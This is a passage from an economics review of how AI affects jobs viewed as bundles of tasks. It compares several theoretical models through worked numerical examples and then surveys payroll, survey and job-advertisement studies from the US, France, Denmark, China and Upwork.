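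We also can't tell from these cases how common strong bundles are. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) notes that technology executives brought up radiology several times at Davos in January, and that it also appeared in a White House paper. Radiology became famous because Hinton's forecast failed. Occupations that shrank as predicted get less attention, so a list of well-known cases will contain too many that survived.

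Looking at many occupations at once avoids this problem. Kristen Broady of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago grouped occupations by Frey and Osborne's scores and compared what happened to them between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 2.6% in the high-risk group and 6.3% in the moderate-risk group, and rose by 1.9% in the low-risk group. Pay rose fastest in the high-risk group. The score distinguished the safest jobs from the rest but put the other two groups in the wrong order. These results are a reason to want a better measure, but they don't show that bundle strength is the right one. The pandemic, which fell in the middle of the period, may also have affected them.

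Three of the four cases also involve older technology: booking websites, accounting software, and image models that each detect one thing. The AI that now writes code can take on much larger pieces of work, so it might split bundles that those tools left intact. Software engineering is the most useful of the four cases for testing the theory because it is the only one whose outcome is still unknown. Economists could estimate the unbundling cost for different kinds of engineers now, publish the ranking, and check in a few years whether the jobs with the weakest bundles were the ones that shrank.

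## Other economic models of jobs as bundles of tasks

Many economists now accept that jobs are bundles of tasks, but they disagree about what links the tasks. For Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), the link is the cost of separating the tasks, and a high cost protects the worker. Five other recent models link tasks differently and often reach different conclusions. In one, a high cost of separation helps eliminate a colleague's job. In two others, a worker can earn more after losing a task.

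### Hand-offs and the order of tasks

The model most similar to Garicano, Li and Wu's is in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Mert Demirer of MIT and his co-authors. They describe work as a sequence of steps. A worker whose job ends partway through the sequence has to spend time handing the work to the next person. Demirer and his co-authors write that this hand-off cost plays the same role as the unbundling cost in Garicano, Li and Wu's theory.

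In their model, a worker's wage covers every skill her job requires, for all her working time. A broad job therefore means higher wages, but it requires fewer hand-offs between workers.

Their three-task example shows how a firm weighs these costs. The paper uses abstract units of skill, which are worth $10 an hour here.

| Task | Wage for the skill | Time needed | Time to hand the work over afterwards |
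|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 an hour | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 2 | $10 an hour | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 3 | $20 an hour | 2 hours | none |

Someone who does tasks 1 and 2 needs both skills and earns $40 an hour. The firm can divide the work in four ways.

| Jobs | Cost if hand-offs take no time | Cost with hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate jobs | $90 | $185 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 together, task 3 separate | $160 | $180 |
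| Task 1 separate, tasks 2 and 3 together | $150 | $240 |
| One job | $300 | $300 |

With three separate jobs, the person on task 1 earns $30 an hour and spends one hour on the task and three hours handing it over. Combining tasks 1 and 2 avoids that hand-over. The combined job takes 3.5 hours at $40 an hour, which costs $140, and task 3 adds $40.

Now suppose AI does the difficult part of task 1 and a person only checks the result. Checking still takes an hour but requires less skill. If that skill is worth $10 an hour, three separate jobs cost $105 and combining tasks 1 and 2 costs $110, so the firm splits the job. The hand-over still takes three hours, but those hours now cost less. The two arrangements would cost the same if the skill were worth $20 an hour.

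If AI instead shortens task 1 to 12 minutes and the worker needs as much skill as before, the combined job costs $13 less than splitting the work, compared with $5 less before AI.

In this model, AI that only assists can break up a job by making the worker's time less valuable, whereas in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* it leaves the job whole. The authors don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

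The order of the steps matters too, because a person can let AI do several in a row and check only the last. The paper's example has three steps, with time units treated here as minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 95% |
| Second | 6 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 30% |
| Third | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 90% |

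If the firm considers each step separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. But AI can also attempt all three while the person checks only the end result. About 26% of these attempts succeed, so she needs almost four on average, at four minutes each, for a total of 15.6 minutes. AI then does the second step even though the person is better at it.

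The saving depends on a four-minute check of the final result being enough to reveal a mistake in any of the steps. That is plausible for a program that either runs or doesn't. But a financial report based on the wrong data can look good, so someone would have to check the data before AI continued. If a person has to step in halfway, both her own task and the tasks around it are less likely to be automated.

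In another example, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest arrangement is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are consecutive, AI does both and the total falls to about 24 minutes. An exposure score would be the same in both cases. A two-task model can't capture this difference either, because a step can lie between two others only if there are at least three.

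### The most expert task sets the wage

The worker who did tasks 1 and 2 earned $40 an hour because her wage covered both skills. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto assumes that a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so she would earn $30. A firm therefore pays an expert's wage even for the simple work the expert does. But if the firm gives the simple work to someone else, the next person to receive the work has to reconstruct what that person did.

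In an invented example, an accountant who earns $80 an hour advises clients about their taxes. A junior who earns $25 an hour prepares the tax returns, which take six hours each. The accountant then needs an hour to understand each return before she can discuss it, which she wouldn't need if she had prepared it herself. AI later cuts the preparation to one hour, whoever does it.

| | Cost if the junior prepares the return | Cost if the accountant prepares it |
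|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $230 | $480 |
| With AI | $105 | $80 |

Before AI, the firm saves a lot of money by employing the junior. With AI, the hour the accountant spends catching up costs more than the firm saves on wages, so she runs the AI herself and the junior loses his job.

Gans's most important result for this debate is that protecting a bundle "can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role" that used to do the automated task. The example shows one way this can happen. The accountant keeps her job because her advice depends on knowing the return, and for the same reason the firm no longer wants anyone else to prepare it.

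Garicano and colleagues conclude that bundling protects jobs. Their model describes a single job, so it can't show what happens to a junior colleague. In the example, the human time needed before the advice can begin falls from seven hours to one. Counting only accountants would suggest that bundling had preserved employment, so a fair test of the theory must also count the juniors.

The firm may later have trouble finding accountants, because people learn the job by preparing returns. Fahn and colleagues cite a separate paper on this problem by Garicano and Luis Rayo, who study whether apprenticeships remain viable when AI does more of the junior work.

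In Gans's model, AI can also move tasks between people without doing any of them. Suppose the accountant answers letters from the tax office, which takes her an hour each and costs $80. If the junior answered one, the firm would pay him $25 and the accountant would spend an hour catching up, for a total of $105. AI that summarises the correspondence could cut her hour to 15 minutes. The junior's answer would then cost $45 and the firm would give him the letters. The accountant's job is narrower, but no machine has taken over any of its tasks. Her hourly wage stays the same because advising clients is still her most expert task. (*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* looks for such regrouping in job postings.)

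So AI helps the junior if it mainly makes his work easier for the accountant to follow, but it can replace him if it mainly makes the work quicker. The two-task model leaves out the first effect, because in that model AI either assists with a task or does it.

Gans also finds that gradual technological change alters the content of jobs much more than it lowers firms' costs. A firm that has already divided its work sensibly saves little by slightly moving the boundary between jobs. A study that measured only productivity could therefore miss changes that workers would notice every day.

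The tasks that remain after automation can also be combined in new ways. In his essay for EIG, Gans describes a hospital where AI begins to read images. The hospital could ask radiologists to both advise other doctors and oversee the AI, or it could hire a specialist for the oversight. The first arrangement favours people who can do both tasks, and the second favours people who are very good at one. According to an earlier abstract of *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a skill that had no effect on wages before AI can become the main thing employers pay for. In the two-task model, by contrast, the human can only be left with a task she already did.

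### When every task has to go well

Gans has also written a model with Avi Goldfarb in which tasks depend on one another's quality. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* reprints the abstract. An O-ring is a rubber seal, and the failure of one destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer used the name in 1993 for production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product.

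The focus effect that Imas describes comes from this model. A worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and *a* measures how productive she is. If she divides her time equally, the quality of each task is *ah*/*n*. The value of the output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together:

(*ah*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The firm can rent a machine that does one task at quality *θ*. If machines take over *k* tasks, the worker divides her time among the rest, and output becomes

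*θ*<sup>*k*</sup> × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

Suppose *ah* is 12, the job has four tasks, and each machine works at quality 4 and costs $200 to rent. Each unit of output sells for $1. The last column shows what the firm has left to pay the worker and keep as profit.

| Tasks automated | Quality of each human task | Output | Revenue after renting the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 81 | $81 |
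| 1 | 4 | 256 | $56 |
| 2 | 6 | 576 | $176 |
| 3 | 12 | 768 | $168 |
| 4 | none | 256 | −$544 |

One machine isn't worth renting, but two are, because the first makes the second more valuable. If the machines improve steadily from quality 3 to quality 4, the firm does everything by hand until quality reaches about 3.7, and then automates two tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb conclude more generally that firms may have to automate several tasks together, and may do so suddenly even though the technology improves smoothly.

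Once the firm has automated two tasks, the worker does the other two at twice the quality, and the firm has more than twice as much left after paying the rent. If she gets part of that gain, her income rises, even though nothing in this version of the model makes the tasks costly to separate. Her bundle is weak by Garicano, Li and Wu's definition, and they expect her to risk being replaced once demand is inelastic enough.

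The two predictions can both be true, because a worker's pay can rise while her occupation shrinks. Imas says employment still depends on how much more customers buy. It also matters whether the 576 units represent more of the service or a better service, since a client with one lawsuit may gladly pay for a better defence but doesn't need seven defences.

The table also shows that the worker becomes harder to replace as her job gets narrower. When she has only one task left, she does it at quality 12, so replacing her with a machine of quality 4 would cut output by two thirds.

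But the firm has more reason to look for a better machine at that point. Imas and his co-author Soumitra Shukla imagine a $10 million investment that would automate one task. The firm would save the worker's whole salary if this were her last task, but would still have to employ her if she had 19 others. One reader of their essay concluded that such workers would become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

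This reader's worry seems justified if machines keep improving. In the two-task model, the unbundling cost protects the worker only while there are two tasks to separate. In the O-ring model, concentrating on the last task protects her only until a machine can match her at it.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson assume that tasks stay together and ask what happens when a machine takes over one of them anyway. They don't model why tasks stay together, but they suggest that communication is part of the reason. For example, most professionals file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows why she spent the money. In effect, their model treats tasks as hard to give to another person but easy to give to a machine. Garicano, Li and Wu instead assume that giving a task to AI also has a cost, which can be high enough to keep the task with the worker.

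Autor and Thompson argue that the effect of automating a task on a job's pay and employment depends on how difficult the task is. When computers took over the easier tasks of accounting clerks, the clerks' pay rose and their number fell. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, and their pay fell while their number rose.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) distinguish two effects of losing tasks. The loss of tasks acts like a fall in demand, because there is less work to do. A change in the difficulty of the remaining tasks acts like a change in supply, because it changes how many people can do them. An occupation can experience both at once. Across the occupations they studied, a one-standard-deviation rise in required expertise went with an 18% rise in wages, whether the number of tasks grew or shrank.

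Autor and Thompson's lecture slides add taxi drivers and proofreaders, who make an even sharper contrast.

| Occupation | Change in employment, 1980–2018 | Change in hourly pay, 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | +249% | +16% |
| Proofreaders | −60% | +44% |
| Other occupations | +49% | +20% |

Satellite navigation presumably made it less important for taxi drivers to know the streets, while spelling checkers automated the easy part of proofreading. But most of the growth in the number of taxi drivers came after 2000, and ride-hailing companies also let people drive passengers without a traditional taxi licence, so navigation is unlikely to explain all of that growth.

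The same occupation can also go through both of the changes in Autor and Thompson's model over time. Amazon's inventory systems took much of the thinking out of warehouse work. The company now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and Autor and Thompson cite a newspaper report that the remaining roles could become more technical, better paid and scarcer.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* predicts that employment will fall when AI takes a task from a weak bundle and customers buy only a little more. It makes no general prediction that pay and employment will move in opposite directions. Garicano argues that pay will fall because more people can compete for the remaining task, an argument that applies best when the lost task was the difficult one. In that case Autor and Thompson agree with him about pay but expect employment to rise.

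Some evidence counts against Autor and Thompson's prediction about employment. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of how economists measure exposure, summarises a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. They found that only automation that lowers the expertise a job requires predicts both stagnant wages and job losses. Autor and Thompson would expect the stagnant wages but not the job losses, because they assume that demand is elastic. The combination makes more sense if demand is inelastic, as in Garicano, Li and Wu's weak bundles. Klein Teeselink and Carey caution that having only 39 countries limits their study's statistical power, so it is too early to reject Autor and Thompson's prediction.

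### Less pay for the same tasks

In the model by Fahn and colleagues, AI lowers pay without taking over any of the worker's tasks, because it makes satisfactory work much easier but excellent work only slightly easier.

The employer can't see how hard the employee works, only whether the result is good. Suppose a good result is worth $48 and a bad one is worth nothing. Excellent work always produces a good result, while satisfactory work does so three times out of four. The employer can withhold pay after a bad result but can't fine the employee.

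To get excellent work, the employer has to pay at least

(*c<sub>H</sub>* − *c<sub>L</sub>*) / (1 − *q*)

for a good result. Here *c<sub>H</sub>* and *c<sub>L</sub>* are what excellent and satisfactory work cost the employee in effort, and *q* is the chance that satisfactory work turns out well anyway. The pay must also be high enough to keep her from leaving.

With the effort costs from the earlier example, excellent work takes $10 worth of effort before AI and $8 with it, and satisfactory work takes $6 before and $1 with it. Before AI, an employee who does only satisfactory work saves $4 of effort but has a one-in-four chance of losing her pay. The pay for a good result therefore has to be at least $16, because a quarter of that is $4. With AI she saves $7 by doing less, so the pay has to be at least $28.

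Suppose another job would leave her with $4 after subtracting the dollar value of her effort. If the employer wants only satisfactory work, it can pay her just enough to leave her with the same $4.

| | Pay for excellent work | Employer's profit | Pay for satisfactory work | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $16 | $32 | $10 | $26 |
| With AI | $28 | $20 | $5 | $31 |

Before AI, the employer asks the worker for excellent work. With AI, it settles for satisfactory work and cuts her pay from $16 to $5. After subtracting the cost of her effort, her gain falls from $6 to $4. The employer's profit also falls, from $32 to $31. If she had used AI to do excellent work, they would have had $40 to share, but the employer would have had to give her too much of it.

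The employer would prefer that she didn't use AI at all, but it may be unable to stop her.

A strong bundle doesn't help her here, but a better alternative would. If another job left her with more than $15, even satisfactory work would be expensive, so the employer would go back to asking for excellent work. Fahn and his co-authors therefore argue that unemployment benefits and other policies that improve workers' alternatives can preserve good jobs as well as redistribute money.

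The result also depends on how often satisfactory work turns out well. If it turned out well only half the time, the employer would need to pay just $14 for excellent work with AI, and the good job would survive. This problem should therefore be more common in routine marketing copy than in work where carelessness soon shows.

Fahn and colleagues distinguish the number of tasks in a job from how much judgement the worker uses in doing them. Garicano, Li and Wu's job boundaries concern the number of tasks. An employer can turn a job that requires judgement into one that mostly consists of following a procedure without changing the number of tasks. If employers are doing this, performance bonuses should shrink among workers whose tasks haven't changed, and pay differences between them should narrow.

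### A lawyer and her paralegal

A law firm helps clients buy small businesses. A paralegal collects and files the seller's contracts, reads them and marks unusual clauses. A lawyer then writes a list of risks for the client and negotiates with the seller. Suppose AI becomes able to mark the clauses and write a decent list of risks. The table applies each model to both jobs.

| Model | Lawyer | Paralegal |
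|---|---|---|
| Garicano and colleagues | Only negotiates if her bundle is weak, but still does both tasks, with AI's help, if it is strong | Only collects and files if the bundle is weak |
| *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* | Checks the AI's list, even if she would have written a better one | Keeps the filing if handing it over is quick enough |
| *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* | Earns the same per hour, because negotiating is her most expert task | Loses the job if only the lawyer knows enough about the case to run the AI |
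| *O-Ring Automation* | Spends more time on each negotiation and can earn more | Collects documents more thoroughly and can also earn more |
| Autor and Thompson | Earns more, but the firm employs fewer lawyers | Earns less, but the firm employs more paralegals |
| Fahn and colleagues | Does the same tasks but loses the bonus for a careful list | Does the same tasks but loses the bonus for careful reading |

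The models differ most about the paralegal. In Gans's model, the job can disappear, while Autor and Thompson expect more people to do it for less money. Autor and Thompson assume that paralegals will still do the collecting and filing, but in Gans's model the firm can move those tasks to someone else. Gans's prediction is more convincing if the lawyer can file the documents in the few minutes she needs to start the AI. If tracking down the contracts takes days, Autor and Thompson's prediction looks better, because the firm will want someone cheaper than a lawyer to do it.

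Two of the models predict that the lawyer will earn more, for different reasons. In *O-Ring Automation*, she spends more hours on each negotiation and earns more because she negotiates better. In Autor and Thompson's model, the job has lost its easier part and fewer people qualify for it, so her pay could rise even if each negotiation took as long as before. The firm's time sheets would help distinguish the two explanations.

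A fall in her pay would also be ambiguous. If she now only negotiates, and the firm has begun to hire good negotiators who have never practised law, her bundle was probably weak. But if she still writes the lists and negotiates, and has lost only her bonus, AI has lowered her pay without breaking up her job.

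## What labour-market data say about the theory

To test the theory on a whole economy, a researcher would need to know how costly it was to separate each job's tasks before AI arrived, how many of those tasks AI can do, and what later happened to employment and pay. The cost has to be estimated from data that predate AI, because the researcher might otherwise infer it from which jobs survived.

No study seems to have all three yet, mainly because nobody has measured unbundling costs for more than a handful of jobs.

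### What a test would look like

With all three measurements, the researcher could sort jobs into four groups. Garicano and colleagues would expect roughly the following.

| | AI can do few of the tasks | AI can do many of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bundle | Little change | A narrower job, and fewer workers if demand is inelastic enough |
| Strong bundle | Little change | The same job, done with AI's help |

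Most studies compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, without separating weak bundles from strong ones. Their results can therefore appear to conflict when they don't. Suppose AI reduces employment by 12% in exposed jobs with weak bundles and has no effect on exposed jobs with strong ones. An exposure study would find a 6% fall in a country where half of the exposed workers are in jobs with weak bundles, but a fall of only 1.2%, which is hard to distinguish from zero, in a country where a tenth of them are.

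*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* makes a more general version of this point. When firms redesign jobs because of AI, a study that measures only exposure mixes up the effects of the redesign with those of exposure, and the error can go in either direction. Gans therefore wants researchers to measure how firms regrouped the tasks, but few studies do this. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, most research on labour demand ranks whole occupations or industries by how much AI is likely to affect them and then compares their trends.

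Liu, Wang and Yu use a design that would suit the theory better in a World Bank working paper on 285 million US job advertisements. They compare occupations that are similarly exposed to AI but differ in how vulnerable they are to being replaced by it. But bundle strength is supposed to explain that vulnerability, so a test of the theory would instead compare similarly exposed occupations with different unbundling costs.

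### Young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns people in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million US employees each month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 jobs the exposed group had at the start, it had 89 at the end, which is 19% fewer than the 110 it would have had if it had kept pace with the rest. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

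An exposure score is the same for a 23-year-old and a 45-year-old in the same occupation, so this result supports Garicano, Li and Wu's claim that exposure alone is a poor forecast. It is less clear whether the result supports their argument about weak and strong bundles. Junior employees may have weaker bundles because they do more work that can be written down and checked. Consistent with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, such as that in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge acquired through practice.

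But the age gap also has a simpler explanation, because the decline came from companies hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, and any cutback in hiring hurts people who don't yet have a job most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, since the gap between more and less exposed jobs also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. Still, neither finding shows that bundles are responsible.

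Another of their results is more relevant to the theory. The AI company Anthropic publishes data on what people ask its model Claude to do, and classifies the requests by whether Claude replaces human work or complements it. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's replacement use. For workers aged 41 to 49, it was 2.4 points higher for each standard deviation increase in complementary use. This supports part of the theory, because Garicano, Li and Wu also expect AI's effect to depend on whether it takes over a task or assists with it. It doesn't test their explanation of why AI takes over in one job and assists in another.

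The classification also doesn't quite match Garicano, Li and Wu's, because a policy adviser's request for a complete brief might count as replacement even if she then edits the brief and remains responsible for it.

The size of the gap also depends on what the researchers hold constant. The next table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

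| Held constant | Difference in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

With all three held constant, the difference is no longer statistically significant. Education may explain the difference instead of AI, or AI may have its effect through education, if AI is best at what people learn in college. More and less exposed occupations had also followed different trends before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The authors call their findings descriptive and say in a post for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that no single study is definitive.

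The evidence on pay doesn't clearly support Garicano's argument that a narrower job attracts more competition and pays less. In the ADP data, companies adjusted employment and left base pay largely unchanged. In other US data, Azar and colleagues found lower wages in exposed occupations but no detectable change in employment. Researchers disagree about whether pay or employment has changed, but neither result is strong evidence against his argument.

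The pattern in France is similar to the American one. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts have also ended. Total employment at firms that say they use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms. The French data don't include a measure of bundle strength, so they don't show whether the missing jobs were weak bundles.

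Other American studies don't find that young workers are affected differently. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, studied 368 million job advertisements. They found 8.6% fewer advertisements in the most exposed quarter of occupations than they would expect from less exposed jobs in the same city and industry, but no change in the mix of junior and senior positions. This could be consistent with the payroll data if employers advertise the same proportion of junior jobs as before but give more of them to experienced applicants. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant change in advertisements or layoffs in exposed occupations.

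### Employers that adopted AI

These comparisons mostly rely on what AI could do in an occupation, not on which employers use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, have data on both employers' AI use and workers' outcomes. They worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, teachers, lawyers, office clerks and customer support specialists. They linked the answers to official records of each worker's earnings and hours.

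About 8% of chatbot users whose employers did not promote chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, compared with about 17% of those whose employers did. The new tasks included drafting with AI, checking its output and writing rules for its use. Of all users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%, even for people who used chatbots every day.

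Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations. The theory could explain this if all 11 were strong bundles, where it predicts that people keep the job and put the time AI saves into the rest of it, but that would be surprising. More likely, chatbots in 2024 couldn't do much without a person prompting them, so employers had little opportunity to split even the weak bundles. If so, the Danish results don't distinguish the theory from its rivals. They do show that the content of jobs can change a good deal without affecting pay, which a study of wages alone would have missed.

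Their findings on young workers are harder to reconcile with the theory. Early-career employment has also fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at workplaces that don't. If employers were splitting weak bundles and giving the junior tasks to AI, the decline should be larger at workplaces that use it.

This reasoning can fail because employers compete with one another. Suppose two banks each arrange 90 loans a month and each loan takes an hour of staff time. One bank adopts AI, halves the time per loan and takes 30 clients from the other. It now arranges 120 loans in 60 hours, while its competitor arranges 60 loans in the same time. AI has cut staff time by a third at both banks, so a comparison between them would show no effect. But the two losses would match only by coincidence, which is unlikely to happen in many occupations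 at once. The Danish evidence therefore does count against the idea that employers were already replacing young workers by splitting their jobs, at least until the end of 2024.

Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, often to IT support or clerical work, where employers don't insist on formal qualifications. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give people access to expertise they would otherwise lack. Garicano argues that easier entry hurts the pay of people already in an occupation, but so far too few users have moved to affect them much.

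### Which tasks AI takes over

Klein Teeselink and Carey conducted a much larger study, using job advertisements in 39 countries. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), advertisements fell by an average of 6.1% after the release of ChatGPT in occupations where AI could automate many of the tasks. This is close to what Cerina and colleagues found for the United States.

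The effect on wages depended on which tasks AI could do. Pay rises when AI can handle a human resources specialist's paperwork and leave her the difficult conversations and judgement calls, but falls when AI can do the more specialised work, as with some junior software engineers. Autor and Thompson would predict this pattern.

It only partly supports Garicano's argument about pay. The specialist's paperwork is presumably easy to separate from her conversations with employees, which would make her bundle weak. Yet her job pays more after losing the paperwork. Klein Teeselink and Carey measured the expertise that tasks require, but not how hard the tasks are to separate. A test would need both measures, because the expertise a task requires doesn't determine how easily it can be separated. Simple paperwork, for example, can be tightly connected to the rest of a job.

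They also found that advertisements fell more in countries with strict employment protection. They explain this by firms' reluctance to hire people they can't easily dismiss if AI might soon be able to do the job. Hiring can therefore fall before AI has taken over any tasks, and researchers who study advertisements could mistake this caution for unbundling. Caution could also explain why young Danes lost ground whether or not their employers used chatbots, since any employer can worry about the future. But this explanation is weaker in Denmark than elsewhere, because firms there can hire and fire cheaply.

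### Whether jobs are getting narrower

Besides job losses, the theory predicts that where a bundle is weak, the people who remain will do fewer of the tasks that AI can do. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, come close to checking this directly. They collected 752.6 million job advertisements from five Chinese recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026, and identified 44,479 different tasks in them. Each task has a score for how much of it a language model could take over.

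The share of exposed tasks in job advertisements can fall because employers advertise fewer of the more exposed jobs or because those jobs come to include fewer exposed tasks. Suppose half of all advertisements are for bookkeepers, whose tasks are 80% exposed, and half are for nurses, whose tasks are 20% exposed. Then 50% of the advertised tasks are exposed. If bookkeepers fall to 30% of advertisements, that figure drops to 38%, although neither job has changed. It also drops to 38% if bookkeepers remain half of advertisements but the exposed share of their tasks falls to 56%. The second case is the narrowing that the theory predicts for a weak bundle.

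Chen and colleagues found that job advertisements changed almost entirely through shifts between occupations, rather than through changes in the tasks within each occupation. Occupations with many tasks exposed to AI lost a large part of their share of advertisements. The exposed tasks declined much more slowly, because other occupations also include them. Within the occupations that employers still advertised, the mix of tasks stayed about the same on average.

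This result counts more clearly against the theory's account of weak bundles than any other economy-wide result. If AI were commonly taking over some of a job's tasks and leaving the rest to people, the remaining job advertisements should have listed fewer exposed tasks. Instead, Chinese employers seem to have advertised fewer exposed jobs without changing the tasks in them. AI that replaced whole bundles at once would produce this pattern, but so would an economic slowdown that hit exposed occupations hardest. Chen and colleagues say their results fit both cyclical and technological explanations.

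What Chen and colleagues found isn't decisive. Employers often reuse old advertisements, so the text may change more slowly than the work. A flat average could also hide offsetting changes, with weak bundles becoming narrower while other jobs took on more exposed tasks. Where bundles are strong, the theory predicts what they found about the contents of jobs, but it doesn't predict that those jobs should disappear.

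### Freelance projects on Upwork

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, published in November 2026, is one of the few studies that look at bundles themselves. Three of its authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. It cites Garicano, Li and Wu's theory but doesn't test it.

The authors sorted about 37,000 ChatGPT conversations, from January 2025 to June 2026, into the work categories that Upwork uses for its job postings. To examine the postings in more detail, they reduced more than 3,000 descriptions of activities to just over 400 standard tasks. A posting's *task bundle* is the set of different tasks it contains. It shows what a client wants to buy in one project, which may be quite different from what a freelancer does all week.

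If people were simply using ChatGPT in place of freelancers, the kinds of work common in ChatGPT should be losing share on Upwork and other kinds should be gaining it. To test this, the authors divided each category's share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork postings in early 2023, then checked which categories had gained or lost share on Upwork.

| | Gained share on Upwork | Lost share on Upwork |
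|---|---|---|
| Relatively common in ChatGPT | 6 categories | Fits substitution |
| Relatively rare in ChatGPT | Fits substitution | 14 categories |

The two cells that fit substitution contain 43 of the 63 categories. Tossing a coin for each category would put about 32 there, so substitution explains something but leaves many exceptions. (Gaining share doesn't necessarily mean more work, because the total number of postings also fell for at least part of this period.)

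Six categories grew despite heavy ChatGPT use. Bundling could explain this, but the study doesn't show that the work in those categories was hard to split up. Clients' needs or better software could also have kept them growing, so this result can't show whether the theory is right.

The authors also compared AI-related job postings with other postings. A posting counts as AI-related if the client asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or wants someone to improve what an AI has produced. These postings contain slightly more tasks, 3.35 on average compared with 3.19. The combinations of tasks are also less familiar. On average, 8.4% of the pairs of tasks in an AI-related posting had appeared together in fewer than 200 postings before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other postings. Both tasks in such a pair were nearly always familiar separately. For example, a client might want someone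 to generate a video with AI, then edit it and add motion graphics.

The larger bundles in AI-related projects are better evidence that AI creates new bundles than that it strengthens or weakens old ones. Many AI-related postings are for work that hardly existed before 2023, and a project that adds an AI tool to ordinary production work will almost inevitably combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before. The larger bundles would contradict the prediction that AI makes weak-bundle jobs narrower if AI had taken a task out of these projects and the projects had grown anyway.

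OpenAI's usage data also suggest that people are taking on tasks outside their jobs. Among work-related ChatGPT messages about tasks specific to an occupation, 43.5% concern an occupation other than the user's. This fits Gans's model, in which an accountant with AI can take over what a junior colleague used to do, better than it fits a model in which a job can only keep its two tasks or lose one.

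Fixed budgets are about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects of the same type posted in the same month. Hourly contracts suggest that this is mostly because the projects involve more work, not because AI makes freelancers more valuable. On those contracts, the advertised rate is only 1.5% higher for AI-related projects, but freelancers work 41% more hours in the first 90 days. If an ordinary project took 100 hours at $40, a similar AI-related one would take 141 hours at $40.60 and cost 43% more, almost entirely because of the extra hours. The budgets also don't show whether workers keep a larger share of the revenue, because what clients earn from the projects is unknown.

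Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Upwork makes money when clients hire freelancers, and OpenAI presumably wants people to believe that its products create work. Outsiders can't easily check the private data, but the report states that its comparisons are descriptive and that neither company's users represent the whole labour market.

A more serious problem for testing the theory is that freelance work is already separate from the jobs of the client's own staff. Strong bundles will therefore be rare on Upwork, so it is hard to learn from its data what protects them.

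### Measuring bundle strength

Researchers have proposed several measures of how jobs combine tasks. None was designed to measure unbundling cost, but some could be useful.

*Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) estimates how people divide their working time, using surveys that ask American workers how often they perform each task. The median occupation has 19 tasks, but on average the top three account for about 31% of the work. These estimates could improve exposure scores, which often give a task that fills the day the same weight as one that comes up twice a year. They also quantify EIG's point that exposure may be concentrated in a few tasks or spread across the whole job.

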